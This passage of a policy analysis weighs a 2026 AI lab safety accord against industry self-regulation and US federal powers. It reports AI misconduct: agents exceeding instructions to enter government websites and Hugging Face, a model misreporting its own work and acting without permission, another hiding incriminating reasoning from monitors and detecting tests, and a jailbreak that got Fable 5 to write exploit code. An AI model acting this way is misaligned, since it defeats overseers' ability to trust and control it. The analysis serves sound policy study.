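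The accord itself sets no penalty for a breach that comes to light. In the earlier formula for an expected penalty, p × q × F, the size of the penalty, F, is zero, so better detection alone would not give a lab a legal reason to comply. A detected breach could still damage the lab's reputation. Asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

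Victims can sue, but mostly under laws unrelated to the accord. After the Hugging Face break-in, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI under a California statute on computer access and fraud. That case depends on what OpenAI's models did, not on whether OpenAI broke a promise. A company could therefore lose such a case even if it had honoured all four of the accord's steps, and ignoring them would not necessarily lead to one.

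### What the auditors would check

The external auditor is the accord's only check from outside the company, so the value of that check depends on who the auditor is and what they measure. As things stand, each company will choose and hire its own auditor, and auditors don't have to be accredited. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is accurate.

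Suppose two companies promise to stop their models from getting into systems without permission. The first hires engineers who spend two months trying to make a model escape and record whether the alarms go off. The second hires a consultancy that helped write the company's controls, and asks it only to confirm that a monitoring policy exists and that staff have read it. Both companies would have met the deadline for hiring an auditor, but readers could easily mistake the second report for a finding that the model is safe.

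It is also unclear what standard the auditors would apply. An auditor of company accounts checks them against accounting rules that the company didn't write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work, and the minimum standards for those controls are also internal. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on best practice, which could eventually produce a common standard, though still one written by the industry.

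The board committees may have little to review at first. They are supposed to meet by 31 January 2027, the day the internal standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could therefore review compliance before seeing an audit.

Competent auditors may also be scarce, because few people have both of the skills the job requires. AI specialists know how a model might deceive a test, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's records and withstand pressure from a client. Desai mentions one attempt to combine these skills, in which the American accountants' professional body and a firm called AIUC pair a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

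The payment problem is harder, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that AI safety claims still come from the companies' own tests or from vendors they select, whereas firms that audit public companies need accreditation from an independent board under government oversight. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Some states are considering mandatory audits, but under the accord the companies choose and pay their auditors.

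### The model OpenAI held back

The labs have also shown restraint when no law required it. On 28 September 2026, the day before the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI withheld it because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

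The tests found that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

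In this case, self-regulation worked much as its defenders say it should. The people who knew the model best found faults that an outside regulator might have missed, and the company acted within days or weeks of the planned launch, when a government might still have been requesting documents. The company also gave up a product it could have sold, which is evidence against the claim that labs will never put safety ahead of revenue.

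Zeff calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, but the circumstances make it hard to know how much to generalise from it. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites, and Brockman was due at the White House the next day. OpenAI might have made the same decision at another time, but in September 2026 it had unusually strong reasons to look careful.

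OpenAI also chose the standard that the model failed to meet. The faults Jain described were regressions, meaning that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Such a comparison can show that a model is getting worse, but not that the earlier one was safe. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when OpenAI released it on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

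OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more inclined to stay within what users had authorised. But Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported more worrying findings from OpenAI's own safety report. The model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones, could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was unusually good at recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

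Within four weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite serious concerns and held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions may have been right, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on the tests that mattered, but outsiders had no independent way to judge either one. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the second decision, but wrote that without mandatory standards the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, and was still waiting for answers to his questions about that model.

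## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

The labs first made promises to the White House in 2023, so their record is short. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers, power companies, investment banks and aircraft manufacturers have policed themselves for longer, some with a strong public authority behind them and some without.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much. They also graded their own progress. One of the association's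 board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

King and Lenox could run this test because federal law already made factories report their toxic releases. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that figure. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

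Members were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. It was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

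A second comparison covered the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so without a comparison group the programme could easily have looked like a success.

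*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a worse result in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. To separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, the study predicted participation from other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. This works only if those facts had no separate influence on pollution, which is hard to prove. In both studies, members did no better than non-members, but the size of any harm is uncertain. Both are about pollution, and the programme may have done more for emergency planning or worker safety.

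Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of chemical accidents. King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and some outside pressure, either from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The September 2026 AI accord provides for an external auditor from the start, whereas Responsible Care went without one for 16 years. But the accord shares the programme's other weakness, in that it specifies which teams and committees companies should set up but not how safe their models have to be.

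### Factories under inspection

Some promises to self-regulate do change conduct. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

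The finding about threats is compatible with the case for a backstop, because it fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to try persuasion first. A company that volunteers under threat may only want the threat to go away. Heavy inspection appears to help because it reminds companies that they could face enforcement but doesn't accuse them of anything.

The facilities chose whether to make a commitment and officials chose where to inspect, so some of the pattern may come from differences between facilities that the researchers couldn't measure. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". They could not test how it performs without such enforcement, because every facility in the study also had to obey the Clean Air Act. No such enforcement exists for most of what the AI labs have promised.

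### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The most admired example of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities set it up to inspect their own plants after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

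The utilities had strong reasons to care about each other's safety. Another accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident exceeds one operator's insurance, all the others have to pay too. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government nuclear regulation, says the operators became each other's insurers. AI labs have no such arrangement, so if one lab causes a disaster, its rivals may suffer from the backlash, but they don't have to pay the victims.

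INPO sends a team of experienced people into a plant to watch how the staff run it. It has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*), so many inspectors have done the jobs they are judging. The team then grades the plant, and INPO has traditionally shown the grades to the other utilities' chief executives in private. A chief executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face those peers, and the plant may also pay more for insurance. According to Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

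If an operator still refuses to improve, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. They quote Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO closely and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely has to turn to the NRC, but each utility knows that it could lose the right to run its plant.

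INPO and the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which took effect in September 2013, provides for them to exchange operating experience and data, while the NRC keeps its legal responsibility for licensing. Under a newer agreement, from December 2022, the NRC scheduled a meeting with INPO in August 2026 to discuss how INPO accredits plants' training programmes.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told E&E News that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after that accident, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. The safety record is consistent with INPO having worked, but we can't tell from it how much INPO contributed.

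The system also depends on secrecy. INPO doesn't publish its plant reports, which probably makes staff more open with inspectors but prevents the public from checking the results. Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' coalition opposed to a New York reactor, complained to a US senator that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO, although INPO didn't have to share what it found. INPO went to the NRC voluntarily in the two cases. A regulator that stopped doing its own inspections would learn only what the industry chose to tell it.

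The NRC's independence can also weaken. In 2025 it agreed to consider only new risks or safety issues when reviewing reactor designs that the Department of Energy has already tested and authorised. *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reports warnings from scientists and former regulators that this could endanger public health. If operators believed the NRC would never refuse them, INPO would lose some of its influence too.

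### Industry bodies under a federal agency

In two other American industries, the law gives a private body power over companies and has a federal agency oversee it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Reformers have proposed similar bodies for AI.

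| | FINRA, under the SEC | NERC, under FERC |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must obey** | Almost every broker that deals with the public | Companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid |
| **Who writes the rules** | FINRA proposes them, and the SEC approves or rejects them | NERC proposes them, and FERC approves them or sends them back |
| **Who checks** | FINRA's examiners | NERC and its regional bodies |
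| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business, with an appeal to the SEC | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, which FERC can review |
| **What the agency holds in reserve** | The SEC can change FINRA's rules, punish brokers itself or withdraw FINRA's registration | FERC can order NERC to write a standard, fine companies itself or withdraw NERC's certification |

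These bodies differ from INPO because their rules are binding. A broker can't avoid FINRA by resigning, since it would then have to stop dealing with the public. The arrangement also lets a small agency supervise a large industry. In 2008 FINRA was the main regulator of about 5,000 brokers, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The industry paid for FINRA through fees.

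NERC's standards for the power grid were voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of those standards, and in response Congress made compliance compulsory in 2005.

Legal powers don't help if the agency and the industry body are slow to use them. After a freeze shut down Texas power plants in 2011, staff at the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the industry's reliability body (NERC) recommended that generators protect their equipment against cold weather, but the industry adopted only voluntary guidelines. In February 2021 another freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards that August.

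Two layers of supervision can also miss the same problem. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous investment fraud until December 2008, even though FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage and the SEC had received detailed complaints about him. The SEC had the legal authority to demand his records, but its staff lacked the expertise or persistence to check whether his trades had happened.

### The investment banks that volunteered for supervision

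In 2004 the SEC began supervising entire investment banks, including parts that no American regulator had previously overseen. The programme was voluntary, but banks that joined could use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed, and they avoided restrictions that European law placed on banks without a supervisor for the whole group. The five banks the SEC directly supervised were Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

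About 13 SEC monitors met the banks' staff regularly and read their financial reports, and a separate office had seven inspectors. They knew that Bear Stearns was borrowing heavily and held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed. They also knew that its risk managers were understaffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so closely with traders that their independence was in doubt. But the SEC Office of Inspector General found that the SEC made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or the borrowing.

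Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JP Morgan, with support from the Federal Reserve. It was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. The SEC had also departed from its own procedures, approving four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them. It let the banks' internal auditors do work on risk controls that its rule reserved for external auditors, which is a warning for an AI accord that relies on external audits.

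The Inspector General did not claim that weak supervision caused Bear Stearns to collapse. The SEC division that ran the programme called the report flawed but accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. Better supervisors might not have saved the bank during a financial panic, but they could have pressed it to reduce its risks while it still had time.

By late September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and the other two banks had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

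The SEC lacked one part of capacity, legal authority, because no law gave it power over the banks' parent companies and a bank could leave when it liked. That only partly explains the failure, because the SEC could have attached stricter conditions to the capital rules that had attracted the banks. Its staff were likely to detect a problem but very unlikely to act on it, so the expected penalty was close to zero.

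### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority that the SEC lacked. No airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies its design, and the agency can ground one at any time. But the law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing employees checked much of a new design against federal rules and approved documents on the FAA's behalf. As with AI labs, the argument for delegating is that the builders know their product best. The government could also never hire enough people to check every part of an aircraft.

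The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 with new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew. Delegation was supposed to let the FAA see what was happening inside the company, but those employees still had their careers at Boeing to consider.

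The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records, but both parties supported the aircraft certification reforms that Congress passed that December.

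The FAA therefore lacked access and independence before the first crash. Afterwards it had most of the information it needed but still hesitated. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already grounded it.

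Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. If they were right, compliance did not prevent two crashes in five months. Bear Stearns had also met the SEC's requirements before it collapsed. An auditor who checked an AI lab only against the lab's own safety framework could likewise find full compliance and miss a serious risk.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

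Only a few companies train frontier models, which should make supervision easier, because companies in a small group can watch each other and notice when one breaks the rules. INPO had 27 members when the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it, and only six companies signed the AI accord.

But nuclear utilities had less reason to compete than AI labs do. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so one that shared its best safety methods seldom lost customers. A frontier lab that opened its newest model to inspectors from a rival could lose its lead. An INPO for AI would probably need inspectors with no ties to other labs, although many of the best-qualified people work at those labs.

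Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Researchers could tell whether Responsible Care worked because a law made factories report each year how many pounds of specific chemicals they released, whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent unit of danger. A count of the times a model misled its testers depends on the tests, which each lab designs differently, and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The weakness of an AI programme might therefore go undetected for longer than Responsible Care's did.

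AI also has no agreed standard of safe design. Aviation regulators could argue about how many sensors a flight-control system needs because engineers already understood what happens when a sensor fails. Nobody knows as much about which training methods reliably prevent a model from deceiving its users. FINRA and NERC could also draw on practices their industries had developed over decades. An AI body with the same legal powers would have much less to put in its rulebook, so it would depend more on the judgment of its staff.

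Finally, AI has no long accident record. After n years without an event, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its yearly rate is below 3/n. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, which puts the likely rate below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor each year. Five AI labs that had each gone four years without a catastrophe would have only 20 lab-years between them, a record compatible with a yearly risk of up to 15% (3/20) at each lab.

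Even that calculation makes the AI record look better than it should, because it assumes the risk stays the same from year to year. Most reactors run for decades with the same basic design, but labs replace their leading models within months. A year of safe experience with one model may therefore be little evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

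## What can the US federal government compel a lab to do?

As of early December 2026, Congress had never passed a law requiring a lab to obtain a licence for a frontier model or to test one before release, but it had three serious proposals to change that before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had been drafting a similar power to block models in September, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

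President Trump has not claimed such a power. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up the voluntary pre-release review scheme. Its section on frontier models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that sentence limits only what the section itself authorises, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, and two of Anthropic's models went offline around the world.

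### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in NewsTimes. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.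 Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer's address or credit card doesn't establish citizenship, and one business account may serve hundreds of employees. Guessing would have been reckless, because wilful violations of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

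The shutdown was therefore so broad partly because Anthropic had not verified its customers' citizenship when it signed them up. A lab that had done so could have kept serving Americans under the same letter. The letter also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally or training a successor, which matters if the danger comes from the model rather than from foreign users.

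### What was wrong with Fable 5?

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

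The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

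Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

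If those tests are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone a new ability to attack computers. The tests don't fully answer the government's concern, because a jailbreak that revealed something trivial might later reveal something dangerous. Anthropic itself had said that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But that applies to every lab's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

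Officials have not published the evidence that would settle the question. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, was asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISSI as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the centre thought the model was dangerous despite good safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its findings.

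### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

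By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a common industry standard.

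Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official might describe a licensing decision this way, although no statute provides for one. The government had used a binding power to obtain voluntary commitments. Anthropic would not be fined for breaking them, but it had good reason to expect another letter from Commerce if it did.

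### Can using a model count as exporting it?

Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had regularly sent such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. But applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

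The order also relied on deemed exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the regulations treat this as an export to India. This rule applies only if the company *releases* technology or source code to the foreigner, so the order's legality depends largely on what the user of an AI model receives.

The case is clearest for the model's weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. Fable 5's customers never had the weights; they sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would have applied mainly to foreign employees, and might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

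Another theory treats the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that this theory avoids the difficulty of showing a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models, without naming any class of answers or any controlled item they might help to produce. To justify blocking a Canadian nurse's questions about her rota, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate such questions from dangerous ones, which is the fact in dispute.

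The order depended on the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. BIS's own past advice makes this hard to defend. The agency concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations. It took the same view of software on an American server, provided that foreign users couldn't download it or receive its code, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

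The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model one either. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because the regulations expressly exclude object code but not AI models.

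Critics also questioned the provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to people from everywhere. Another allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice process. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters didn't require one.

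Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. This defence is somewhat at odds with the argument that customers never received the software, but lawyers often plead such arguments as alternatives.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which examines the letter's text, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Based on these arguments, Commerce probably had a strong legal case for restricting foreign employees' access to the weights but a weak one for restricting ordinary users.

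No court has decided whether the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Future challengers would also have limited grounds to sue, because the Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. They could mainly claim that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

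A BIS rule of November 2026 narrows the old advice on remote access, but it controls chips and leaves the question open for models. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also formally deleted the export-control category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). To restrict a model's weights now, Commerce would have to write a new rule or send another letter.

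### The other federal powers

The president can also restrict dealings with foreigners by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury already uses that law to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the law bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Like export controls, it is aimed at foreigners, so it would be poorly suited to stopping a lab from releasing a dangerous model to Americans.

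The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, and demand information about industries that matter to national defence. President Biden used the power to demand information in Executive Order 14110, which made labs report their largest training runs and safety test results until President Trump rescinded it. A president could restore the reporting requirement without new legislation, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act. The reports would help officials detect a problem, but the Act's powers to demand information and priority service do not obviously include the power to forbid a lab from releasing a model. The Act can also protect companies from antitrust claims over some government-approved voluntary agreements, which might help labs that want to slow development together.

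As a customer, the government can attach conditions to what it buys. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and an agency could require independent safety testing in the same way. The government can also stop buying from a lab, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But a lab can turn down a contract, and a lab that accepts might meet the conditions only in the version it sells to the government.

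Consumer-protection law comes closest to enforcing the labs' own promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, so it could pursue a lab that told customers it had tested a model for dangerous capabilities when it hadn't. The FTC can demand documents, and its remedies can be severe. In 2021 it made a photo-storage company, Everalbum, delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. But it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order, and its investigations often take years. It would also struggle to act on a safety framework so vague that nobody can tell whether the lab broke it. If a lab has made no promises, the FTC can still pursue it for unfair practices, but it must show that they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury, which is difficult before a new kind of accident has happened.

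Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The same principle would cover a lab that hid a serious safety failure while selling shares, and labs that list on the stock market will have to disclose much more about their risks. But the law protects investors rather than the public, so a lab could tell its shareholders that a model might help someone make a biological weapon and then release it without breaching its duty to disclose.

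Prosecutors can use computer-crime law against people who break into systems with AI, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. The law is less useful against a lab whose model breaks in by itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, because for the main offences prosecutors would need to prove what a person intended.

### Stopping a model without a standard

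The export order took Fable 5 offline within hours, on a Friday evening, which none of these other powers was likely to do. Its speed answers the common objection that governments are too slow to act on AI. But it was quick partly because officials did not have to publish a test that the model had failed, give Anthropic a hearing, or let another department check their reasoning.

The four members of Congress asked Lutnick what he would need to see before lifting the order, who would decide, and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. A month after the order, Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained that the public still had no official notice of what had triggered or ended it. Other labs also had to guess at the government's criteria. That June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's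 request, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, although no published rule required it to.

Officials have some reason to avoid fixed rules. A detailed public threshold could help attackers or show them what the government knows, and it might be out of date within months. Kessler told the House that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the government can keep the technical evidence secret and still publish a standard that sets out who decides, how quickly, and how a company can appeal.

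It could also let the two sides argue from the same criteria. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same things. If officials scored it higher, they would have to say which new ability they thought it gave an attacker. Bailey would go further and attach a set response to each level of severity, so that a company would know in advance which findings could lead to a shutdown.

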